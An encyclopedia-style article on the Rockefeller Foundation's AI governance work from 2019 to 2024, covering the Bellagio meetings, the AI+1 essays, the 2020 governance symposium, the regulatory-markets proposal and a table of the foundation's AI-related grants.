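# The Rockefeller Foundation's AI governance convenings and grants, 2019 to 2024

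## The foundation and its October 2019 meetings on AI at Bellagio

The Rockefeller Foundation is a private philanthropy in New York, set up in 1913 by the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. It works mainly on health, food, energy and economic opportunity. In 2019 it held assets of $4.93 billion and paid out $146.3 million in grants, according to its *2019 990 PF* (2020), the yearly US tax return in which a private foundation must list its grants. Its total charitable spending that year, including staff and programme costs, was $225.3 million. By 2023 that figure had nearly doubled, to $440.0 million, according to the tax data on ProPublica's *Rockefeller Foundation* page.

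The Rockefeller Foundation makes grants and holds convenings, its word for invited working meetings that it hosts or pays for. The two often overlap. In 2019 the foundation gave grants to Climate Finance Advisors and the US SIF Foundation for meetings at its Bellagio Center, a conference and residency centre on Lake Como in Italy that has been in use since 1959. According to the foundation's tax returns, as reproduced by the grant-search site Granted AI, the centre hosted 40 convenings and 102 residents in 2022, and 48 convenings and 114 residents in 2023. This came to 920 people in all in 2022, 38% of them from the United States, and 1,117 in 2023, 40% of them from the United States. Running the centre cost $6.1 million in 2023.

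In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a two-month summer study of how machines might use language, form concepts and improve themselves. His proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The foundation gave $7,500, and the project ran for five weeks in 1956, according to the foundation's *Seventy Years After the Birth of AI, the Work Begins*. Rajiv Shah, the foundation's president, retells the story in his foreword to its *AI+1* (2020), the collection of essays that came out of the 2019 meetings, and the foundation can fairly claim to have been an early patron of AI. In 2019 its staff turned from what machines could do, the subject of the 1956 research, to who should decide what machines are for.

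### The Month of AI

In *We're Designing a Responsible AI Future*, Hunter Goldman, then a director of innovation at the Rockefeller Foundation, announced "A Month of AI in Bellagio" as it began. Goldman described a month-long residency programme and three conferences, each a week long. Staff had planned these over months of talks with experts. The foundation had earlier held a themed month at the centre on human behaviour with ideas42, a non-profit that applies behavioural science to social problems.

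The opening conference was to frame the rest of the month. Goldman's agenda ranged from algorithmic bias to the institutions that might govern AI to what it means to be a human with agency. He also wanted participants to leave with joint projects. He reasoned that a project is more likely to succeed if people from several fields shape it and someone with passion and influence then champions it. He did not expect the first deliverables until 30 days after the conference ended.

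The fullest public list of attendees is the caption of a group photograph that Zia Khan, the foundation's senior vice president for innovation, published in a Rockefeller Foundation post in July 2020. It names 45 people, including the economist Mariana Mazzucato; Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition; the Brazilian lawyer Ronaldo Lemos; several heads of foundations and non-profits; and Khan, Goldman and other staff. The list is incomplete, since it omits Hilary Mason, a data scientist who contributed to *AI+1*. Khan's and Goldman's later accounts describe a single gathering in October.

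Shortly before October 2019, the foundation also took on the philosopher Tobias Rees. He was to help it "brainstorm and build" a programme on AI and society during 2019–2020, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Tobias Rees Selected as a Rockefeller Foundation Resident*, which Philanthropy New York (2019) reposted on 30 September. Rees ran a programme at the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles research organisation, on how technology changes what it means to be human. Some of that interest is visible in Goldman's agenda. It is less clear what became of the planned programme. Rees wrote nothing for *AI+1*, which mentions him only where two of its authors cite him.

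Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist who studies technology users in the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia), attended the opening conference and wrote a short account of it. In *Rockefeller Foundation Workshop on Responsible AI Futures*, Arora (2019) gives the dates as 9–12 October, which makes it four days long rather than a week. She wrote that the participants had varied professions but came primarily from "the Anglo-Saxon region" (the English-speaking countries), and that US concerns dominated the discussion. Participants talked at length about decentralising technology and the harm done by financial technology and facial recognition.

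Arora did not dispute that accountability matters, but she thought the subject looks different in places where resources are scarce. People there value AI for efficiency and everyday administration. Governments and companies work closely together as part of development, and large platforms that combine many services have an appeal that the Bellagio discussion missed. Users also tend to be enthusiastic about new technology, while many in richer countries have grown wary of it. She still found the meeting informative, partly because it showed the assumptions that Europeans and Americans bring to policy.

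The foundation's description is compatible with hers. In his introduction to *AI+1*, Khan lists the participants by profession (technologists, philosophers, economists, lawyers, artists, philanthropists) but not by country. He concedes that the meeting lacked some voices it needed, but does not say whose.

Arora was giving one person's impression, but the notes on contributors in *AI+1* allow a rough check. Of the 14 authors, 11 worked at organisations based in the United States, three at organisations in Europe and none at an institution in the Global South. The essays cover a somewhat wider range of places. Claudia Juech, who ran the Cloudera Foundation, describes a tablet app that guides health workers through the diagnosis of sick children in Burkina Faso, where about 1,150 clinics, 70% of the country's total, had adopted it by January 2020. Jake Porway, the founder of the data-science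 charity DataKind, writes that foreign innovators in Kenya have collected data that never goes back to Kenyans. Yet decentralisation, the theme that Arora singled out as American, is prominent in two of the longest essays. She was therefore right about who wrote the published record and what it emphasised. The foundation gave no breakdown by country for the meeting as a whole, though it gives one for the centre's later years.

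### The essays in *AI+1*

The collection appeared in July 2020, nine months after the meeting and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Khan calls it a notebook of ideas, neither comprehensive nor prescriptive. On its launch page, the Rockefeller Foundation drew three themes from it: AI reflects the values of the system around it; AI should serve society's goals, but today it mostly serves the market's; and responsible AI development needs "a new rule-making system", because self-regulation is not enough. These themes concern AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI, and are broad enough that almost anyone could agree with them. The essays make more specific arguments that can be tested.

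Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, begins with a piggy bank from his childhood that sorted coins by size. He later realised that vending machines work in much the same way. A disc of the right size and weight falls through a slot and trips a counter. The mechanism doesn't measure what a coin is worth, so it can accept a metal slug as a coin. He describes search engines, spam filters and social media feeds as sorting machines too. They use hundreds of attributes instead of size and weight, and many now rely on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to tell good from bad. Engineers revise them continually as people find new ways to cheat.

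O'Reilly concludes that fixed rules cannot govern such systems. Someone has to choose an outcome, measure whether the system achieves it, and keep changing the mechanism until it does. He separates "microgovernance", the constant improvement of the algorithms, from "macro-governance", the choice of the outcome, and thinks technology companies are good at the first and bad at the second. It is hard for engineers to turn a human wish into an objective function, a quantity for the machine to maximize or minimize. Google counted a search as a success if the user left and did not repeat it. Facebook wanted to bring people together but chose to maximize engagement, measured by time on the site and posts read and liked, which led to division and compulsive use.

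He then applies the same reasoning to companies. Once boards began to pay executives in stock, he argues, managers came to serve a single objective, shareholder value, and the market became a machine that nobody fully controls. He says chief executives' promises to consider workers and the environment are futile while that objective remains. He wants to rebuild the market around human flourishing.

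The Facebook example supports the argument better than the Google one. O'Reilly complains, without citing a source, that more than half of all searches now end on Google's own services. But a user who reads the answer on the results page and leaves has passed the test that he praised. The websites that no longer receive the visitor lose out, and O'Reilly does say that Google once served them too. So an outcome can be good for one group and bad for another, and his scheme needs someone with the authority to choose between them, but he does not say who.

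Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University, would give the job to existing regulators, legislatures, courts and the press. She argues that these bodies need evidence before they can make and apply law, and that companies withhold it by invoking trade secrets. Nobody can tell whether a result was unintended without knowing what the developers intended. She therefore asks for access to training data, successive versions of an algorithm and documents that record its purpose, and for officials with the mandate and technical training to read them.

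Schaake favours qualified transparency, an idea she takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Companies would not have to publish everything, and scrutiny would rise with a company's size and its effect on the public. A system that handles schoolchildren's data would get close oversight, while one that checks the colour of paint in a factory would get little. Governments could also write accountability into their purchasing contracts. Schaake notes that engineers themselves cannot say where an algorithm ends up after endless iterations. This weakens the case for inspecting code, and an inspector would learn more from the companies' documents, if the companies kept them.

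Andrew Zolli, who oversaw social-impact work at the satellite-imagery company Planet, is the most hopeful of the essayists, though he starts from inequality. A friend in a declining industrial city told him that AI would happen to his community and not for it. Zolli asks how societies might return an "AI dividend" to citizens, for example as shorter and more dignified work. He expects human judgement to become more valuable as prediction gets easier, because people must still decide how to use the forecasts. He offers chess as evidence that people can live with being surpassed. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing itself 44 million times and found strategies that no human had used, and people learned from it and kept playing. But people play chess for its own sake, and no employer saves money by replacing them at it, so chess is weak evidence of how AI would affect his friend's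 city.

Maya Indira Ganesh, a technology researcher at Leuphana University in Germany, doubts that the machines are as independent as the other essays tend to assume. Her example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators found from an in-car camera pointed at the human test driver that she had spent 34% of her time watching a television show on her phone and had looked up about a second before the impact. Ganesh observes that the self-driving car needed an attentive human, who in turn needed another machine to watch her. She had identified 47 patents for devices that register the emotional or mental state of people in vehicles, but a review of a thousand studies had found that facial movements alone are a poor guide to what a person feels. She adds that a patent shows what a company intends, not that the technology works. If she is right,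 a rule that assigns responsibility to "the driver" or "the system" misdescribes the situation.

### Disagreements and the "new rule-making system"

In a November 2020 letter to the guests at the next meeting, Khan wrote that *AI+1* had captured a strong consensus on the need for AI governance (Rockefeller Foundation (2020)). Its contributors do agree on that need, but they disagree about how to govern AI.

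Schaake and Mason differ most sharply over regulation that large companies request. Schaake sees corporate leaders' calls for rules at Davos as progress. Mason calls herself "pretty cynical" about such requests and suspects that the companies want to entrench their position. If every AI model had to pass a review costing about a million dollars, she says, Google could pay but a start-up could not, and the regulation would create an oligopoly. Schaake's sliding scale of scrutiny would partly address this problem by sparing small firms with little effect on the public, though not a small firm whose product was used on children.

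Amir Baradaran, Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Richard Whitt, an artist and two lawyers, have less faith in regulation, which they consider too slow and too weak, and would change the architecture of the web instead. Platforms would have to separate the storage of personal data from its analysis and open a standard interface. People could use the interface to move their data elsewhere or hand it to a trusted agent with legal duties of care and loyalty, much as a house buyer hires their own agent instead of relying on the seller's. A personal AI assistant might eventually do the agent's work. They admit that these solutions are not mature enough even to prototype. They also need a regulator to define and control the interface, so their plan depends from the start on the kind of institution they consider too slow.

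Stefaan Verhulst of New York University proposes that companies appoint "chief data stewards" to share data with public bodies for purposes such as tracking epidemics. This sharing would be voluntary, whereas Schaake would give regulators a right to inspect companies.

Khan's July 2020 post comes closest to describing what the new system would contain. Governments would use their moral authority to set social goals, and the private sector would invent new forms of regulation to meet them. He writes that this does not necessarily mean more regulation, and that it involves more than a search for the right rules. His model is the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which led to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, institutions that have since adapted to changing needs. The launch page adds oversight across sectors, beginning with access to meaningful information and the ability to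 expose harm.

Khan's proposal divides up the labour but does not say what legal powers the new body would have, who would fund it, what would happen to a company that ignored it, or how governments that disagree about social goals would settle on any. In the same post, he quotes Schaake's warning about a "shift to private and opaque governance" a few paragraphs before he gives private actors the task of inventing regulation. The two positions can be reconciled if public authorities set the goals and check the results, but Khan does not reconcile them.

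His analogy to Bretton Woods also needs care. In a second essay in the collection, written with the historian Nils Gilman, Ganesh examines the comparisons that people use for AI policy. "An FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, implies that government inspects each product before sale. "An MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association, implies that the industry regulates itself. Both hide the fact that AI is not one industry or one set of products. Gilman and Ganesh advise anyone who uses such a comparison to state how the new case differs from the old. Bretton Woods differs a good deal from AI governance, because it was an agreement about money that governments made at the end of a war, without asking private firms to write the rules.

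### What became of the projects

Goldman had wanted projects with champions. Khan's introduction to *AI+1* came nine months after the meeting, well after the 30 days had ended. In it, he reports that participants recruited one another to existing work and started new initiatives within days. He says the foundation was eager to see them produce results in 2020 and beyond, but he names none of them.

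In his July post, Khan names two efforts he says the foundation was supporting alongside the essays. The Lacuna Fund was meant to extend the benefits of machine learning in low- and middle-income countries. An "algorithmic vulnerability bounty", then only a concept, would presumably reward people for finding harmful flaws in algorithms, as software companies reward people for finding security holes. Khan does not say that either effort began at Bellagio.

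The foundation followed up with several of the 2019 participants in 2023. Its *Designing a Future for AI in Society* describes them as going home energised, with new perspectives and connections, but again identifies no project that resulted from the meeting. The pandemic may partly explain this. The foundation had to close the Bellagio Center soon after the month ended, as Khan later recalled (Rockefeller Foundation, 2023), and data scientists turned to more urgent work. Some of the initiatives may have gone ahead under other names, and others may have lapsed within weeks.

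Documents link one later meeting to those of October 2019. Goldman closes *AI+1* by promising to bring thinkers together later in 2020 to outline a new system of AI governance, and Khan wrote to them that November, inviting them to meet on 4 December.

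## The governance workshops of 2020 and 2021

The foundation had committed money to the December meeting before it published *AI+1*. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University* (2020) records a grant of $243,430 for Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a residential institute for scholars from many disciplines. Its *The Governing Council of the University of Toronto* (2020) records $210,000 for the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Both grants began on 31 May 2020, and Stanford's ran for a year and Toronto's until 30 August 2021. The grant descriptions are almost identical. Each grantee would produce research papers and project briefs and organise a virtual convening "to determine how to construct systems" for AI governance.

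Zia Khan explained the change of direction publicly that summer. In July he used the Rockefeller Foundation post that invoked Bretton Woods to call for "a bold bet" on a practical framework. In September he appeared with Gillian Hadfield, the economist and law professor who directed the Toronto institute, in Maguire's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a webinar for the technology site Datamation. Hadfield said that calling for governments to write new laws or for engineers to be more ethical was no longer enough, and that somebody had to build the regulatory machinery. She described her own design for it, and Khan told Maguire that he was "a big fan".

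### The symposium of 4 December 2020

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's event page, *Innovating AI Governance* (2020), describes a six-hour online symposium followed by a workshop in February. The organisers thought that earlier gatherings had focused on ethical principles and neglected workable solutions. They wanted to prepare three to five projects, each testing a way of governing AI. By the end of the workshop, each project was to have a work plan, resources, staff and an evaluation plan. These plans went well beyond the grant descriptions, which do not mention prototypes.

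Khan's letter to the guests also set a looser aim. He wrote that there is "no one-time fix" and that AI governance needed a new field. Field-building is philanthropy's term for funding people, papers, meetings and institutions so that a new area of work can sustain itself. In the letter, it covers new ideas, communities, practices and institutions. This aim is hard to fail because almost any well-attended meeting contributes something to a field, so the three to five prototypes are the better test of success.

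Khan asked everyone to read six papers beforehand so they could spend the day in discussion. The Stanford centre supplied three, on the concept of AI, its historical antecedents and what makes people trust it. The first, *AI Level Set* (Guszcza, 2020), described the AI of the day as a set of narrow tools. A program that recognises faces cannot classify tumours, and any such program is reliable only where its training data resemble the conditions of use. Guszcza's cautionary example was the MD Anderson Cancer Center, which spent about $62 million over four years on a system to advise cancer doctors. The system was meant to work much as IBM's Watson had when it won a television quiz. Many cancer diagnoses lack the clear, recorded answers that most quiz questions have, and MD Anderson put the project on hold in 2017.

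The three Toronto papers dealt with governance itself. In *Initiatives in AI Governance*, Zhang (2020) noted that organisations had issued almost a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines between 2016 and 2020, with little to enforce them. Zhang sorted the alternatives by the kind of power a government uses: legal compulsion, economic incentives or persuasion. Incentives leave firms more freedom than direct requirements do, but make catastrophic failures harder to prevent. Persuasion can work where an industry cooperates, but not where everyone must comply.

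Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, compared eleven international arrangements. One was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had voluntarily paused research on recombinant DNA graded their experiments by risk. Their grades became the basis of official US guidelines a year later. For each case, Greenspon asked how large a part non-state actors play, how easily newcomers can enter the activity, how much national security matters, and whether anyone can avoid the rules by going elsewhere. AI looked difficult on at least two of these counts, since he judged it relatively cheap to enter and increasingly tied to national security. The cases included Bretton Woods, Khan's model, but Greenspon's conclusion was more guarded than Khan's. He held that cooperation may fail, and that it needs real benefits for those who join and enforcement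 against those who cheat.

The last paper, *What are regulatory markets?* (Jankovic 2020), summarised a scheme that Hadfield, who directed one of the host institutes, had already published with Jack Clark, then the policy director of OpenAI. The scheme was the only specific proposal with its own paper, so the guests had one finished design when they arrived.

The Stanford centre ran the first session, in which small groups had 70 minutes to discuss what success would look like and how to reach it. Guests were to name the most pressing problem they saw and suggest questions for interdisciplinary teams to study. After a break, the Toronto institute led another 70 minutes of group work on two design exercises. In "Excavating the Why", guests looked for the underlying causes of a problem, and in "What if there were…", they imagined an institution that might solve it. Khan hoped to end the day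 with an initial portfolio of projects, which was ambitious for two short discussions among people who had mostly just met online.

The participant book from the Schwartz Reisman Institute contains 52 biographies and 12 further names. It lists people's institutions but not their countries, though most of the institutions are easy to place. Of the 64 people, 40 were at organisations in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom, seven in Canada and none in the Global South. The other six either had no stated employer or worked for bodies that are hard to assign to one country, such as the consultancy Accenture.

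An employer's address is a crude measure of a guest's ties to other countries. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist at Harvard, grew up in Addis Ababa, and her work had informed policy at Ethiopia's education ministry. Priyank Hirani was a consultant to the foundation's Asia office. Still, Payal Arora's complaint about the Bellagio meeting applies more strongly here, because the organisers wanted models that both rich and developing countries could adopt. The book also lists nobody who worked for a government or a regulator, while about a third of the guests worked for foundations and other funders. Four guests were also outside contributors to *AI+1*: Nils Gilman, Claudia Juech, Marietje Schaake and Richard Whitt.

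### The "Bold action" proposals

The Rockefeller Foundation published a summary of the day, *Bold action and novel approaches*, which was online by March 2021. The foundation described its role as connecting ideas with experts and did not claim to have invented the proposals it listed. Most of them are phrased as questions.

The most ambitious proposal is a new agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that would approve AI systems, monitor them and punish misuse. The foundation argues that such an agency could help the industry, saying that drug makers expanded their search for cures because independent bodies took responsibility for checking that medicines were safe and worked. Gilman and Maya Indira Ganesh had warned in *AI+1* that this comparison needs an account of how AI differs from drugs. The summary includes only a remark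 that AI's uses vary. Unlike a drug, which has stated uses and keeps the same composition after approval, software can change every week.

Certification would need less legislation. The foundation points to the LEED mark for green buildings and to Fair Trade labels, which reward firms for good conduct and give the public a standard to hold them to. It leaves open whether a certifier should assess the company, the model, its safety or its expected benefit, which would be very different schemes. Under one more concrete suggestion, an independent body would write its tests as code, and developers would have to run their models through them and report the scores.

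Two other questions in the summary are whether somebody could regularly audit AI software, algorithms and models, and whether government agencies could buy only AI that has passed as "safe". The purchasing rule is probably the easiest to adopt, because a government can change its own contracts without regulating anyone else. But it cannot work until someone decides what counts as safe, so it depends on the audits or the certificates. Another idea, that people might use "Personal AIs" to question other systems and demand redress, came from work Whitt was already doing before the symposium.

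The foundation's firmest position is that governance should be worked out separately for each use of AI. It argues that automated cars and bail decisions raise different issues, and that teams with technical, legal and ethical expertise should study each in detail before anyone generalises. This approach suited the narrow tools that Guszcza had described better than it suits general-purpose models. By 2023 Hadfield and Clark were pointing out that the engineers who develop a large language model cannot anticipate all its uses. Rules for each use can still bind the hospital or court that adopts such a model, but they don't make clear what its developer must do before releasing it.

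Deepali Khanna, who headed the foundation's Asia office, presented some of these ideas to a wider audience in an Asia Times article. She recommended small trials supervised by a regulator, local rules for local uses, and regulation of outcomes instead of specific technologies. If a system used for loan or job decisions discriminates, she wrote, governments should find and stop the bias rather than regulate how the system works.

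### How a regulatory market would work

The idea of regulatory markets, the only proposal from the symposium with a full theory behind it, also starts from Khanna's point about outcomes. The foundation helped to develop and publicise the idea, but its grantee already held it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, date the proposal's first release to December 2019, more than five months before the grants began. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, trace it further back, to a book that Hadfield published in 2017, and acknowledge money from the foundation and comments from residents at the Bellagio Center in September 2022.

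Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, which they call the technical deficit. Industry standards bodies have the knowledge but no mandate from voters, which they call the democratic deficit. Engineers can settle the design of a steam boiler, but how much unequal treatment a society will accept from a hiring program is a political question. In a regulatory market, government therefore sets the required outcomes, and firms must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which compete to find the best methods.

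Self-driving cars are the authors' simplest case, and it runs as follows.

1. The government sets the highest acceptable accident rate. It may add a limit on congestion, or a broader principle such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private organisations, for profit or not, apply for licences. Each has to demonstrate that its method would keep cars within the limit. One might write a set of rules for manufacturers, and another might build software that supervises the vehicles.
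3. The law obliges every manufacturer to sign a contract with a licensed regulator. The manufacturer may choose which, and may switch.
4. The regulator does the daily work. It might require access to the cars' data, use machine learning to spot risky behaviour, and then order a risk assessment or change the cars' algorithms itself. Its contract and its licence allow it to impose fines.
5. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients. It can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many.

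Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since all must reach the same outcome. Khan compared the scheme loosely to compulsory car insurance, where the state sets the standard and drivers choose among insurers. The comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is that an insurer pays when its client crashes, but a private regulator loses money only if the government notices and acts.

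Hadfield and Clark also think the scheme could work across borders. Each country would license the private regulators it trusted, and a company could pick one licensed in every country where it wanted to sell. Poorer countries could rely on checks made by richer ones while keeping the right to refuse a licence. Hadfield and Clark concede that if every government relied on the others, they would all spend too little on oversight.

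### Objections and replies

A private regulator could be captured by the companies it oversees. They pay it, so it has reason to go easy on them, and a lenient regulator may win more clients. Hadfield and Clark accept this and give three replies: the government can revoke a regulator's licence, it would have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand AI companies, and competing regulators would have a motive to expose a rival that was cheating. The last reply is the weakest, because regulators that see a lenient rival prosper could also copy it.

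They themselves discuss two failures of this kind. Credit rating agencies misjudged risk before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and the law shielded them from liability. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the checks it relied on, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. In the authors' view, both cases show what happens when the state neglects its part. That is a fair reading, but the scheme exists because governments lack expertise, and it still requires them to have enough to judge the private regulators' results. Fees from industry would cover some of the cost.

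Competition between regulators could also fail if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, because so few companies cannot support several regulators. The paper acknowledges this limit, which is serious for the largest models because few companies can afford to develop them.

Outcomes may also be hard to measure, even for cars. Suppose the limit were one serious crash per ten million miles. If a regulator's clients just met that limit and had driven one million miles, the regulator would have about a 90% chance of recording no serious crashes. If its clients crashed twice as often, the chance would still be about 82%, so the government could hardly tell the two cases apart. Discrimination is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what to count. Hadfield and Clark raise this objection to the technical standards for bias that industry bodies have published.

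They answer that outcomes need not be numbers. A government could set a principle, such as no hiring practice with an unjustified unequal effect, and license a regulator that used panels of people, like juries, to judge test cases. It could also look for failures directly, by checking random samples of a bank's transactions or hiring people to try to break into a drone's software. These methods would help with rare events because nobody would have to wait for an accident. However, officials would have more to interpret when deciding whether to revoke a licence under a principle than under a numerical target, and a regulator that had failed would have more room to argue.

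The Toronto institute returned to these problems on 15 April 2024, when it brought together 33 experts from across North America. According to The Hill Times' *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025), they came from large technology companies, AI auditing firms, non-profits, universities and, this time, government. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises their report. The experts found that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and quicker procedures, and that the market needed licensing systems, insurance and guidance. Pilot projects would be needed to test whether the approach worked.

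This adds licensing and insurance to the defences against capture but gives no evidence that they would suffice. It largely concedes the objection about measurement, since a government without clear goals has no outcomes to set. The institute nevertheless calls the idea "no longer just theoretical". Its example is the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, which worked with the firm Armilla AI on an outside evaluation of a customer-service tool. This shows that a company will submit to such a test, but the account mentions no licence, legal duty or government target, so the evaluation was an audit rather than a trial of the idea.

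### What became of the prototypes

The workshop to design the prototypes was scheduled for 11–12 February 2021. The event page gives the year as 2020 in one place, evidently a misprint, since it gives February 2021 elsewhere. The workshop seems not to have happened then. On 25 March 2021, Jankovic (2021), in *SRI and the Rockefeller Foundation partner on building tangible solutions*, described the December symposium as the initiative's first event and wrote that the next step was to adapt the institute's workshop method for use online. Jamison Steeve, a senior adviser at the institute, looked forward to another session "in the spring of 2021".

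There is no known record that this session took place or that any of the three to five prototypes was launched. Either may still have happened, since an invitation-only workshop can leave few records and the Toronto grant had five months left when Steeve spoke. The institute worked with the non-profit AI Global, whose director had attended the symposium, on a certification mark for trustworthy AI. The mark resembles one of the "Bold action" proposals but has no known link to the foundation's grants.

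Regulatory markets have lasted longest of the ideas discussed that day, and the people who proposed them have continued to work on them. In February 2026 Hadfield gave the opening address at a workshop in Paris on "independent verification organizations", which are similar to the private regulators she had proposed. Fathom, the AI-policy group that produced *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, hosted the workshop.

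## The grant record and what the grants produced

The Stanford and Toronto grants that paid for the governance workshops came to $453,430. The Rockefeller Foundation's other known grants for AI governance between 2019 and 2024 came to $170,000. It gave much more for datasets and practical uses of AI. The table combines entries from *Our Grants*, the foundation's online register, with its tax returns and announcements. Users can search the register by programme and size but not by technology, so the table may omit some grants and the totals are minimums.

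| Group | Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Stanford University (US) | 2020 | $243,430 | Papers and a meeting on AI governance |
| Governance | University of Toronto (Canada) | 2020 | $210,000 | Papers and a meeting on AI governance |
| Governance | Apolitical (UK) | 2024 | $20,000 | AI course for public servants |
| Governance | Universidad de San Andrés (Argentina) | 2024 | $150,000 | Guidelines on AI for Latin American courts |
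| | Total for governance | | $623,430 | |
| Datasets | Meridian Institute (US) | 2019 | $1,000,000 | Datasets to counter bias in machine learning |
| Datasets | Meridian Institute (US) | 2021 | $1,000,000 | Lacuna Fund datasets for energy planning in Africa and Asia |
| | Total for datasets | | $2,000,000 | |
| Bias and representation | Black in AI (US) | 2022 | $300,000 | Network of Black scholars and engineers |
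| Bias and representation | Distributed AI Research Institute (US) | 2022 | nearly $200,000 | Research on AI's harms to marginalised groups |
| Bias and representation | Code for Science & Society (US) | 2023 | $500,000 | Satellite research on the effects of apartheid |
| | Total for bias and representation | | about $1,000,000 | |
| Applications | e-GUIDE and Atlas AI (US) | 2022 | $5,500,000 | Satellite data for planning infrastructure in four African countries |
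| Applications | Texas Tribune (US) | 2023 | $250,000 | Public understanding of AI, and AI in journalism |
| Applications | Columbia University (US) | 2024 | $200,000 | Disaster preparedness in two flood-prone areas of Rio de Janeiro |
| Applications | Dara.Network (US) | 2024 | $237,141 | AI products for charities |
| Applications | Turn.io (South Africa) | 2024 | $200,000 | Chat platform on Cape Town's city services |
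| | Total for applications | | $6,387,141 | |
| | Total for all groups | | about $10.0 million | |

More than half of the total comes from one announcement. In August 2022 the Rockefeller Foundation (2022) committed $5.5 million to three years of work with e-GUIDE, a group of US universities that predicts electricity demand in poor countries, and Atlas AI, a Californian company that the foundation had set up with Stanford professors. The Rockefeller Foundation's *2024 990 PF* (2025) lists three grants to Atlas AI between December 2022 and January 2024, totaling $1.86 million, for an index of how vulnerable communities are to climate change. Their dates and purposes fit the $5.5 million commitment, so they are probably part of it, and the table does not count them again. If they were separate, the total would be about $11.9 million.

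AI was a small part of the foundation's giving. The foundation paid out $146.3 million in grants in 2019, $440.9 million in 2021 (Rockefeller Foundation, *2021 990 PF*, 2023) and $199.2 million in 2022 (Rockefeller Foundation, *2022 990 PF*, 2024). Granted AI puts the 2023 total at $275.5 million, and the foundation reported $233.2 million for 2024. The grants in the table are less than 0.8% of the $1.295 billion total for these five years, and including 2020 would lower the share further. Even if the table missed half of the foundation's AI grants, the share would be only about 1.5%.

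The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a Boston philanthropy that specialises in AI and data, gave $66.4 million to 148 organisations in 2023, according to its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), and $73.5 million in 2024. The table lists $1.56 million in Rockefeller Foundation grants for those two years, about a ninetieth as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because McGovern's totals include data science and come from its own full count, but a more complete list of Rockefeller grants would have to be many times longer to close the gap.

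### What the records miss

The register goes back only five years, and the foundation refers readers to its tax returns for the complete list. Some entries appear late. One version of the register begins with the Dara.Network grant of 6 December 2024 but omits the Turn.io grant of the same day, which appears in another version. The register gives the amount awarded and the returns give the amount paid, and the two can differ for years. By the end of 2024, Dara.Network had received $150,000 of its $237,141 grant.

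The 2024 return also lists two grants that involve AI but are not for AI governance. One is to the American Heart Association to apply AI to the study of the molecules in food, and the other is general support for Black in AI. The table's totals exclude both. In December 2024, the foundation gave $500,000 to help local election officials respond to "emerging digital threats". These may well include AI-generated fakes, but the grant description does not mention AI.

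The foundation's tax returns are a poor guide to what its grants achieved. US tax law requires private foundations to report how certain recipients, such as companies, spend their grants. Under each of these grants, the 2024 return repeats the same statement, that the foundation has reviewed the grantee's reports and has no reason to doubt them. It appears even under a grant to a drivers' cooperative that had sent no reports. Apolitical spent its $20,000 and reported in August 2024, but the return does not give the number of public servants who took the course.

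In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) put its AI investments at "more than $18 million". It named four projects that the money had helped: BlueConduit, which locates lead water pipes in American cities; Atlas AI; Dengue.AI, which helps cities prepare for epidemics; and Digital Green, which works with farmers in Africa and South Asia. It did not say when the investments began or list the grants. Of these four projects, only Atlas AI is also in the table.

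Earlier funding may explain part of the difference. The foundation invested $4 million in Atlas AI in June 2018. e-GUIDE, which the foundation dates to 2018, was launched with a $3.8 million grant shared among several universities, according to UMass Amherst. Adding these two sums to the table gives $17.8 million. Its closeness to $18 million is probably a coincidence, because it leaves almost nothing for BlueConduit, Dengue.AI and Digital Green. The foundation may have counted only practical uses of AI, since it mentioned no governance or dataset project. The $18 million built up over several years, while the foundation awarded more than $350 million in 2025 alone.

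### The Lacuna Fund

The two grants to the Meridian Institute, a Colorado non-profit that runs joint projects for governments and donors, supported the largest AI project that has been evaluated. The foundation and Meridian had asked machine-learning experts what hindered their work most. The experts cited incomplete or inaccurate datasets, especially for Africa, South Asia and Latin America, according to data.org's *Data Helps Stabilize Food Insecurity in Sub-Saharan Africa*.

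These places most lacked labelled datasets, which are collections of examples marked with the right answer that machine-learning models learn from. A model that detects crop disease, for example, needs thousands of photographs in which someone has marked the disease. Most such datasets covered North America and Europe, so an app trained on them might fail on a Kenyan farm. Language data was also lacking. During the pandemic, the South African government sent daily updates by chatbot, but the data needed to translate them into many African languages did not exist, as the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate explains in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Lacuna Fund Announces its Second Round of Funding*.

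In July 2020, the Rockefeller Foundation launched the Lacuna Fund with Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Canada's International Development Research Centre (Rockefeller Foundation, 2020). The German development agency GIZ joined them for the work on languages. The Lacuna Fund was a pooled fund, in which one body gives out several donors' money under shared rules, and it started with $4 million. Meridian held the money and managed the fund day to day. The foundation's first $1 million, recorded in its register under December 2019, would have been a quarter of the initial pool if Meridian put all of it in.

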